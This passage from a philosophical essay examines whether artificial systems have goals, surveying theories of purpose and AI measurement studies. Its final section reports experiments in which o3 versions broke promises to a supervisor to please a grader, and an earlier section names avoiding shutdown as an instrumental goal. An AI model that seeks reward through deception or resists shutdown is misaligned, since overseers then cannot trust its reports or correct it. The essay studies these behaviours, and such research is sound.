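After the move, the memory still distinguishes the eight cases. Once the machine resets its memory for another run, nothing in the tray or the memory distinguishes them, so the information has to pass into the surroundings, usually as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. Samengo gives the cost as k × T, which leaves out the last factor. For three bits at a room temperature of 293 kelvins, the minimum is:

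3 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 293 × 0.693 ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A cell gets roughly ten times as much usable energy from one molecule of ATP. The machine could postpone the energy use by taking fresh memory for each run, but the memory would eventually run out. A system that keeps reaching the same end must therefore take in something ordered, such as fuel or blank memory, and get rid of something disordered. Samengo calls this metabolism in a broad sense, and says that nonliving things can have it too.

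This adds detail to the weak causal requirement without favouring any mechanism, but it does not identify which systems have goals. A cup of tea, for example, cools to room temperature from many starting temperatures by giving off heat, so its entropy falls too. Deacon and García-Valdecasas would call this a terminal process, like the fall of a stone. Samengo accepts a broader view, on which any fall in entropy allows an observer to attribute a goal, although observers do so only when it helps them predict what will happen.

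Not every goal involves a fall in entropy either. A croupier who shuffles a new pack of cards starts with one order and aims for any of a vast number of others. A torpedo that searches an empty sea never achieves what it was built to do. Samengo's argument describes what is physically required to reach one state reliably from many, which is different from the conditions for having a goal.

Samengo also draws a stronger conclusion, that agents "do not exist per se" but are constructs of observers. She illustrates this with James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, which opens a door between two chambers of gas only for molecules moving from right to left. The gas collects on the left, as if shrinking were its goal. The entropy of the gas falls, but the entropy of the gas and the demon's memory together does not. Whether entropy falls therefore depends on where an observer draws the boundary of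 the system.

The conclusion does not follow, because although people choose which system to ask about, once they have chosen the gas, its entropy falls whatever they think. Some boundaries also explain more than others. If the demon stops working, as Samengo imagines, the gas stops collecting on the left, which suggests that the demon was directing the process. Her view leads to a regress as well. She describes observation as a goal-directed activity, so if goals exist only for observers, the observer's goal needs an observer too. Samengo suggests that a brain may observe itself, but admits that she has no finished account of the self.

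Naturalism does not support any of the strong causal requirements either. Sachs bases needs on self-maintenance rather than on feedback, in which information only circulates through a fixed structure. This may explain need well, but it does not show that feedback is unnatural, since self-maintenance and feedback are both loops of ordinary physical causes.

A reasonable requirement lies between the weak and strong readings. If a goal is to explain what a system does, some present state of the system must direct its behaviour, so that changing that state would direct the system towards a different end. A thermostat's setting and a cheetah's hunger are states of this kind. A cooling cup of tea has no such state, because the temperature of the room determines where its cooling stops. This requirement comes from the claim that the goal explains the behaviour, not from naturalism alone, and several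 mechanisms could meet it.

### History

The weak history requirement is that goals must have arisen by natural processes. Causal closure applies to the past as well as the present, so a naturalist will expect this of everything that has a goal. But it need not be part of the definition of a goal. If a bacterium had appeared by a miracle last week and followed the laws of physics ever since, the explanation of how it steers towards sugar would be the same as for any other bacterium. A naturalist will deny that such miracles happen, but the explanation doesn't depend on that. The weak requirement also doesn't exclude Swampman, since lightning is a natural process.

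Causal closure challenges the strong requirement that goals come from selection or learning. Past selection can affect a cheetah's turn only through what it left in the cheetah's body, so a physically identical cheetah without ancestors would turn the same way, just as Swampman behaves like Davidson. Selection does help to explain why cheetahs have the eyes, nerves and muscles that make them turn, but this is different from explaining a particular turn.

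An account can therefore be naturalistic with or without a strong history requirement. Defenders of the requirement mainly cite the need to account for malfunction, a reason that applies more directly to the functions of parts than to the goals of whole systems.

Some critics think that history cannot be the source of purpose. Sachs follows Moreno and Mossio in arguing that natural selection presupposes organisms, whose activity already has goals. Selection needs things that reproduce and vary, but these do not obviously need to have goals. Bedau's clay crystals could undergo selection without aiming at anything, and goals might have appeared only later, in more complex descendants. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* makes a more promising case for the organisational account, based on how an organism forms its own structure as it develops. Development is also a kind of history, but it is the individual's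 own history and does not require selection among ancestors.

Soto and Sonnenschein use history differently, tracing how agency arose among living things that had to find food and avoid being eaten. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop any agency of their own. Their narrative may explain why the first goals on Earth belonged to organisms. But to show that goals could not arise any other way, they would need to identify something this history produced that no other process could. Eyes also evolved under these pressures, but a camera can form an image without that history.

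## 2017 to 2026: attempts to detect and measure goals in artificial systems

If a machine can have a goal without an evolutionary past, there should be some way to find out which machines have goals. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several tests for artificial systems, some that compare a system's behaviour with what a goal would require and others that look for signs of the goal inside the system.

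### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Dennett had proposed that a system has whatever goals best predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better someone can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A utility function represents the goal by giving each outcome a value, such as +1 for getting cheese and −1 for missing it.

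A system may pursue a goal badly, so the method tries out every level of competence. At each level, it assumes that the system acts as randomly as it can while still doing that well. For a single decision, the score is:

MEG = the highest average of (ln p − ln (1/n)) at any level of competence

Here n is the number of possible actions, p is the predicted probability of the action that the system actually took, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.8, so the score is:

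(0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

| How often the mouse runs towards the cheese | Average of ln p | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign on the score could distinguish the two cases.

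They also tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to several, the agent's score for reaching the target fell, because more ways of behaving would now succeed. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked as if its goal was to reach only those, which is narrower than the goal its behaviour was designed to achieve.

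The measure also can't always distinguish a goal from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. So if a frog can get a meal only by catching something, the scores can't show that the frog's goal is the meal rather than the catch.

MEG does not exclude the marble either. Suppose someone releases it on the left or right side of a bowl and treats the direction in which it rolls as its action. It always rolls towards the bottom, so it scores 0.69, as high as the perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that the choice of variables matters a great deal. Any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets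 the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. A low score may only mean that nobody has thought of the right goal.

### Allowing for ability

A system can also fail because a task is too hard for it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully a language model uses the abilities it has:

Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

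In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model's towers average 16 cm, although it measures well enough to average 17 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measured only well enough to average 16 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

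To estimate the best a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to find the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, most did not use their abilities fully. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully.

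Another test came closer to the philosophers' idea of persistence. A model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down partway through, and the model could then give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more.

A model that performs below its ability may still be goal-directed. Its developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such training could conflict with careful measurement. The model could then be pursuing brevity or speed, but the score covers only the goal in the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do.

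The method also assumes that a model with several simple abilities can combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked this by reading the models' written reasoning, and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. A lack of planning ability is therefore a less likely explanation, at least for towers of a few blocks.

### Why several goals can fit the same behaviour

Both measures begin with one or more candidate goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which systems anyone could describe as pursuing some goal if they were free to attribute any wants and beliefs to the system. They describe a system only by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. They imagine an environment that sends inputs to the system, reacts to its actions, and sometimes produces a success. The system counts as pursuing that success if no other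 behaviour would have a better chance of achieving it at least once. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes, so it does not have to be the real one.

On this definition, every system can trivially count as pursuing a goal. For example, in an environment where success never happens, all behaviour is equally good, so whatever any system does is the best it could do.

A stricter test is whether some goal and set of beliefs would make a system's behaviour the only best choice. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same three researchers prove that the systems that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same series of inputs. The proof has two parts:

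1. **Every deterministic system passes.** Imagine an environment that offers a three-in-four chance of success at every step, but never again after the system departs from its actual behaviour. If the system never departs from it, it is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs at the first step has a one-in-four chance of never succeeding.
2. **No other system passes.** Suppose that a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. If going left is more likely to succeed, a robot that always goes left does better. If the chances are equal, that robot does just as well. Either way, tossing the coin is not the only best choice.

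A stone passes this test because it always stays where it is, but a bacterium that tumbles at random fails. This changes if a system's memory is limited, because acting at random can then be the best policy. For example, a driver may have to take the second exit from a motorway to get home but be unable to remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one-in-four chance of getting home, which is the best he can do.

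Even when one combination of beliefs and goals makes a behaviour the only best choice, other combinations may do so too. A robot that always turns left at a fork may want an apple and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the apple and believe it is on the right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is a particular problem for language models. Researchers can often work out what an animal believes because they know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, but they may know neither the beliefs nor the goals of a language model. A change in the prompt may also change what the model believes or lead it to play a role, and it can be hard to tell which has happened.

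McGregor and colleagues also find that the beliefs in such a reading may differ from what the evidence supports. Suppose a robot has to deliver a message once. Its first attempt had a 90 per cent chance of working, but the robot cannot check whether it did. If the attempt worked, button A would deliver a second copy, and if it failed, button B would deliver the first. The robot should press B, since a second copy is worthless. Two readings fit everything the robot does. It acts as if it were certain that the first attempt had failed, or its beliefs follow the evidence and it does not value a second success.

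McGregor and colleagues call the result about deterministic systems "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. It does show that behaving optimally for some goal is too weak a test of agency. But the environment in the first part of the proof contains a complete copy of the system's behaviour. Describing the stone as wanting to do exactly what it does takes at least as long as listing what it does, so the description reveals no pattern by Dennett's test of compression. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others, but they suspect that limits on memory and reasoning may help to identify the better interpretations.

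### Whether the measures are objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use variations on the example of the mouse and the cheese.

In one case, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard say that this makes the definition too permissive, since any agent would be directed towards anything beyond its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true only because none of the behaviour counts as goal-directed.

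Conversely, the measure can miss a goal. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid also scores zero, although it may well be looking for cheese. The 1943 definition of purpose had the same difficulty with a torpedo in an empty sea. An experimenter could address the problem by putting cheese in the grid on other days and seeing whether the mouse goes to it.

In another variation, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot affect whether it gets the cheese, so it correctly scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof may cover this case.

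They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs. They think the result depends on how someone models the situation, because the mouse's choices might lead to different states of equal value. But if the goal is to reach the black hole, the formula gives zero either way, since running left makes success no more likely than running right. A mouse that always runs left might score highly for a different goal, being on the left. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no answer in any of the three cases, because the best possible performance is the same as random performance and the formula divides zero by zero.

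A more serious objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it would accept cream cheese, or cheese it could eat only later. Experiments can answer many of these questions. For example, if the mouse ignores the cheese after a meal of grain, hunger is a better explanation than a special interest in cheese.

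A goal can be real even if some questions about it have no answer. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar problem about belief. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but he still believes it is at home and not at the office. Likewise, a mouse may be seeking cheese even if there is no fact about whether it wants cheddar.

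Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that each have to guess what the other will do. As the number of choices grows, the calculations soon become too long to carry out. This is a practical limit on the measure, and they say that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

Their last argument is about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems do not encode goals directly, because many different settings can serve the same goal. But the experiment shows only that this kind of program could not identify the task from the settings. Running each network on both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

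So the conclusion does not follow. A score depends on which actions and outcomes someone chooses to study, just as a train's speed depends on whether someone measures it relative to the track or to another train. But once someone has made that choice, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, whatever anyone thinks of the mouse. The examples do support the more limited claim that no single number represents how goal-directed a system is in general.

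Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather study how agents behave together in realistic simulations, recording features such as persistence without attributing goals. But persistence is always towards some end state, so the observer still has to choose one.

### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to reach a goal square. The model received a text map of the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The researchers checked whether each move lay on a shortest path to the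 goal. The model chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls.

To find out whether it depended on accidental features of the maps, they changed each grid in four ways that left the task equally difficult:

- reflecting the grid
- rotating it by 90 degrees
- swapping the start and goal squares
- exchanging its rows and columns

None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, which is good evidence of plasticity. The result also fits the first of Walsh's two counterfactuals, since the model made different moves when reaching the goal required them.

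The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, and 75 per cent of the rest went towards the key. The 75 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those moves would have gone towards the key by chance, which could be nearly half in an open grid.

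In a third kind of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Together, these results suggest that the model tended to move towards the key even though the prompt gave it no reason to. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

This attraction might be a second goal or only a habit. As with the lever-pressing rats, an experimenter could test which it is by making the result unwelcome, for example by telling the model that picking up the key ends the game in failure. If the model still moved towards the key, habit would be the better explanation.

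### Looking inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that extract information from a model's internal activity. One probe used the activity from just before the model began its written reasoning to predict what was in a given square of the grid. It was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. It located the model's position and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids, but was worse at finding walls. Accuracy fell to about 60 per cent when the probe used activity from after the model had finished reasoning.

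Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent using activity from after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, while guessing would succeed in about 0.1 per cent. It predicted longer sequences better from activity before the reasoning than from activity after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal activity from the wider layout to the next step.

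The maps might explain some of the model's mistakes, since a model with an inaccurate map could make a wrong move while still heading for its goal. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the map that the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

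This is possible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a random error in the recovered map would also make some bad moves look good. Overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent for the recovered maps. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

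A probe can also read information that the model does not use. To test for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the start or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points they tested had no effect. The model evidently uses information about the grid, but the experiment did not show that it uses the maps the probe recovered.

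### Two animats with the same behaviour

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, had already warned that reading information from a brain does not show that the brain uses it, and proposed looking instead at how a system's parts affect one another. The study used animats, simulated creatures with two sensors, two motors and up to four other elements between them. Blocks fell towards each animat, which had to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The animats that did best left the most descendants, which had random mutations.

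After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake. Some of these animats had brains in which signals ran only one way, from the sensors to the motors. In others, the elements in the middle also affected each other. Albantakis compares one animat of each kind. An observer could describe both as trying to catch small blocks, and both would score equally well on the behavioural measures.

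Albantakis nevertheless argues that only the second contains a single entity, distinct from its surroundings. The argument relies on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. A group of elements is integrated if every part both affects and is affected by the rest, so that any division of the group would lose some of these effects. In the one-way brain, some parts affect others without being affected in return. Albantakis calls it "a cascade of switches" and holds that any boundary around it would be arbitrary. On this view, a goal can matter to a system only if the system is a single entity.

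The experiment does not establish this strong causal requirement. The two animats show that equally successful behaviour can come from different causal structures, but not that goals need one particular structure. Albantakis accepts that a one-way network could in principle perform any task if it had enough elements and time. Animats in a harder environment tended to evolve more integrated brains, which need fewer parts, but that is not a reason to think that only integrated systems have goals. Albantakis does not credit even the integrated animat with goals of its own, and thinks these would require far more internal structure.

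The comparison does identify something that tests of behaviour leave out, which is whether a goal is the system's own. A courier delivering a parcel and a woman walking home to the same address may follow the same streets, make the same detours and have the same map in mind. Measures of persistence and plasticity would not distinguish them, and neither would a probe that recovered the map. GPT-OSS-20B headed for the goal square because the prompt told it to, so the goal may have been only the user's. The useless key is harder to classify, because nobody asked the model to collect it. But an association left over from training may be more like a reflex than a goal of the model's own.

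## 2013 to 2026: whether the purposes of artificial systems are their own

Most of what a software agent does begins with someone else's request. Some writers judge whether the agent could still have goals of its own by how it learned, and others by whether it makes its own parts or by who chose its goals.

### Goals from reinforcement learning

Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) compares two ways of training a machine. In supervised learning, a system produces an output and then receives the correct answer. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned this way, and the labels it chose did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system's only feedback is a number, called the reward, and its output affects its next input. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, received the pixels on the screen and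 the change in the score. A move that scored nothing could still lead to a part of the game where high scores were possible.

DQN finds such moves by a method called Q-learning. For each action in each situation, it estimates the total reward that will follow, and it corrects the estimate by an error:

error = R + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the reward just received, Q(now) is the estimate for the action just taken, and Q(next) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that a simple booking program has to compare fares and then pay. Comparing earns nothing and paying earns 10. If γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the program corrects each one by the full error, its first two runs go as follows:

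| Run | Action | R | Q(next) | Q(now) | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare fares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Pay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Compare fares | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Pay | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Comparing fares now has a value of 9, although it has never directly produced a reward. If the program could also click an advertisement, which would give an immediate reward of 2 and end the run, it would still compare fares.

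Butlin holds that a system has goals if it learned its outputs by a process that is sensitive to their usefulness over a whole episode. On this view, AlexNet's function is to classify pictures, much as a heart's is to pump, but it has no goal. Dretske's theory of learning does not make this distinction. AlexNet meets his conditions because its internal pattern for pandas came to cause the label "panda" by accompanying pictures of pandas. Butlin also excludes a program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices never change its situation.

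The hardest case for Butlin is a copy of a trained DQN, made by recording what the original does and using supervised learning to reproduce its moves. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, but counts the original as one even after engineers have stopped it from learning. Two programs that respond identically to every screen would then differ in whether they have goals. Butlin accepts this and a similar conclusion about Swampman, and argues that an account based on present causes would struggle to distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

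But DQN and AlexNet also differ in how they work now. DQN ranks its moves by the future score it predicts for each, while AlexNet ranks its labels only by how well they fit the picture. If the mimic has acquired DQN's ranking, it is hard to see why it lacks DQN's goal. If it has only memorised the moves, it works differently from DQN, and we don't need its history to distinguish the two. Butlin also requires a history because it supplies a standard of success, but this is the selected-effects theorists' argument about malfunction, and it is no stronger here.

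### Self-production

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that no method of training could give a system its own goals, because only a system that makes itself can set them. Like Mossio and Bich, he takes an organism's primary goal to be its own existence. People supply an algorithm's instructions, data and computing environment, so he thinks an algorithm that seems to pursue goals is either acting on someone's behalf or not acting at all. He adds that organisms have no division between software and hardware, and that they must work out which problems matter in a world where information is scarce and often misleading.

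"Setting its own goals" could mean having goals that nobody assigned, or choosing what to aim for. If choice is necessary, bacteria have no goals of their own, because a bacterium never chose to stay alive, yet Jaeger counts them as agents. If the goal only has to be one that nobody assigned, a machine could qualify by acquiring a goal in training that its developers did not want. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B was attracted to useless keys, which would be a small example if the attraction were a goal and not a habit.

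Jaeger could answer that people supplied the data that produced the attraction, but a teacher who lends a pupil novels about the sea does not assign the pupil's ambition to be a sailor. He would do better to rest his case on survival, because a bacterium dies if it keeps failing, while nothing comparable depends on a key.

Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2023), in *From reinforcement learning to agency*, take nearly the opposite view. They regard distinctions between evolved and engineered systems, or between protoplasm and silicon, as relics of limited technology. One of their examples is a flatworm placed in water containing barium. Its head degenerates, but within a week or two the worm turns a handful of genes up or down and grows a new head that tolerates barium. Flatworms do not meet barium in the wild, so selection cannot have favoured this particular response.

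The flatworm is good evidence that an organism can reach a goal by means its ancestors never used, but it is weaker evidence about machines. Seifert and colleagues estimate a system's agency by how efficiently an observer can predict and control it, and they accept that the estimates depend on the observer. An engineer may have good reason to treat a worm and a robot alike on this basis, even if only the worm's goals are its own.

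### Imposed ends

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, agrees with Jaeger that an AI system's ends come from outside it, but bases this claim on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but the system built from it gets its ends from design, training and deployment, as a bed gets its end from the people who make and use it. People may also impose different ends at different levels of an AI system, from the chips to the trained model to the service a company sells, and these ends can conflict.

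Fourie uses this account to explain instrumental goals, which are means that serve many ends, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Some follow by hypothetical necessity, Aristotle's term for what an end requires. For example, to buy a ticket when sales open on Monday, an agent must still be running then. Others arise by accident, when training, users' requests and infrastructure combine in ways nobody planned.

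"Imposed" probably does not cover ends that training produced but nobody wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The tendency began by accident, as Fourie could point out, but it became stable. Aristotle himself argued that the products of chance do not occur regularly, so the agent's later runs to the right were not accidents. If the regular growth of teeth is evidence of an end, so is the agent's regular running to the right, and nobody imposed that end. Fourie can still say that the agent has no nature that fixes this end, because more training could replace it, but training can also change what a dog wants.

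### Machines that want

McShea's *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that machines as well as organisms could have goals, but that a machine that only drew inferences would have none. Wants, he argues, are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. He illustrates this with a purely logical being that sees a bear charging. It works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing, because these facts do not imply that it should care. A machine could have goals if a larger field directed a smaller part within it, as field theory requires.

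McShea's argument excludes fewer machines than it seems to. It starts from Hume's point that no set of facts logically implies a want. That point is about how propositions are related, and it does not limit what an electrical state can make a motor do. The number that makes a chess program prefer checkmate, for example, is not the conclusion of an argument. Every running computer is a physical thing, so few real machines, if any, run on pure logic in McShea's sense.

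McShea can accept this, because he allowed that the containing field might exist only in software. He suspected, however, that physical containment works better and might need new hardware. If a field can exist only in software, any stored value that affects many steps of a program might count as one. To exclude such values, McShea would have to add a condition, perhaps that the value changes slowly and brings the smaller steps back when they stray.

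### An agent books a flight

A single invented case makes the accounts easier to compare. A developer trains a language model to predict each next word in a large body of text. The model can now continue a story about a travel agent, but Butlin would say it has no goals, because its predictions during training never affected the text that came next.

The model then trains on thousands of imitation travel sites. A grader, here a program, scores each run 1 if a confirmation page appears with the right route, date and price, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the choices in successful runs more likely. The developer then freezes the model's settings and releases it. A traveller tells it to book a seat on Friday's flight for under £300.

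This second stage can give the agent a goal by Butlin's test, because each click changes the page it sees next. For a chatbot whose training scored only single replies, the result is less clear because it depends on what counts as one output. If the whole reply is one output, nothing follows it, and the case resembles the slot machines. But if each word is an output, the reply is an episode, because every word changes the input for the next.

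The traveller's instruction, what training rewarded and what the developer intended usually agree, but they can separate:

| Situation | Traveller's instruction | What training rewarded | What the developer intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fare is available | Buy it | Buy it | Buy it |
| A confirmation page appears, but the payment has failed | Try again | Stop at the page | Try again |
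| The only fare under £300 is for students, and the traveller is not one | Buy it | Buy it | Ask the traveller first |

A thousand ordinary bookings would not reveal which of the three the agent was pursuing.

On the feedback account, the agent has a goal if it compares the page with some fixed standard and acts on the difference. When an airline rejects the card, the difference remains, so the agent tries another airline. When a payment fails but a confirmation page still appears, the agent will try again if its standard is a seat on a Friday flight, and stop if its standard is the confirmation page.

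On the ecological account, the agent also meets both of Walsh's conditions. It would have used a different site if the seat had been there, and it would have looked for a Saturday flight if the traveller had asked for one. Fulda would still call the goal derived because the traveller supplied it. On the intentional stance, the agent has whatever desire best predicts its behaviour. "It wants a seat" and "it wants a confirmation page" predict the same behaviour in ordinary bookings, and Dennett would prefer whichever predicted it better in unusual ones.

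On the selected-effects account, the agent's goal depends on what training preserved. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing language models by the computations that influence their actions, which gain or lose influence through selection during training. Here, training strengthened the computations that led to pages the grader accepted. A frog's ancestors ate real flies, but the imitation sites sold no real seats, so no training run ever obtained one. The agent's history therefore supports the page, rather than the seat, as its goal. A follower of Millikan could reply that training also gave the agent a mechanism for matching its actions to instructions, and that this mechanism acquires a new, derived function with each instruction. Someone who thinks functions require copying would reject both answers.

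Two accounts deny that the goal is the agent's own. On the organisational account, the agent would need to maintain the conditions of its own existence, and booking seats does not repair its chips. The fees might pay for the repairs, but then the self-maintaining system includes the company and its staff, and the agent is at most a part of it. Searle attributes the purpose to the traveller, because the traveller is conscious.

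The answer under field theory depends on which version is used. The instruction stays in the text that the model processes at every step, while the individual clicks vary, so it resembles the virtual field that McShea allowed in 2013. But it doesn't physically surround anything, which McShea and Babcock later required a field to do.

| Account | Verdict on the booking agent | Requirement that decides it |
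|---|---|---|
| Feedback | It has a goal, fixed by the standard it corrects towards | Causal: correction of errors |
| Selected effects | Its trained parts have functions, and Butlin adds a goal for the whole | History: selection or learning |
| Organisational | It has no goal of its own | Causal: self-maintenance |
| Field | It has a goal if a field can be virtual | Causal: guidance by a larger structure |
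| Ecological | It has a goal, which Fulda counts as derived | Causal: adjustment to circumstances, then the goal's origin |
| Intentional stance | It has whichever goal best predicts it | None of the strong requirements |
| Searle | Only the traveller has the goal | Composition: a nervous system that produces a conscious mind |

Four of the seven verdicts depend on a causal requirement, but each requires a different kind of cause. Material matters directly only to Searle.

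### What training selects for

A system trained by reward need not aim at reward, just as natural selection favours leaving offspring without giving every animal that goal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model is reward-hacking when it does something that its designers did not intend but that earns a high reward. It is reward-seeking when it works out what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A program that spun in circles for points in a boat-racing game was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its designers wished.

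Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. They used documents because describing a grader's preferences in a prompt may signal to the model that it is being tested.

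They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version changed its behaviour when its belief about the grader changed, whereas a fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates in both columns. This sensitivity to belief is better evidence of a goal than GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to keys. The comparison also resembles the test that distinguishes a rat pressing a lever for food from one pressing out of habit. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences changed less when the documents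 set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers.

The test does not show why a model follows the grader. The model may seek approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model may show on some kinds of task but not others. Reinforcement learning does not always produce this tendency. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this training, and did not find the effect.

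How varied the training was may partly explain such differences. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

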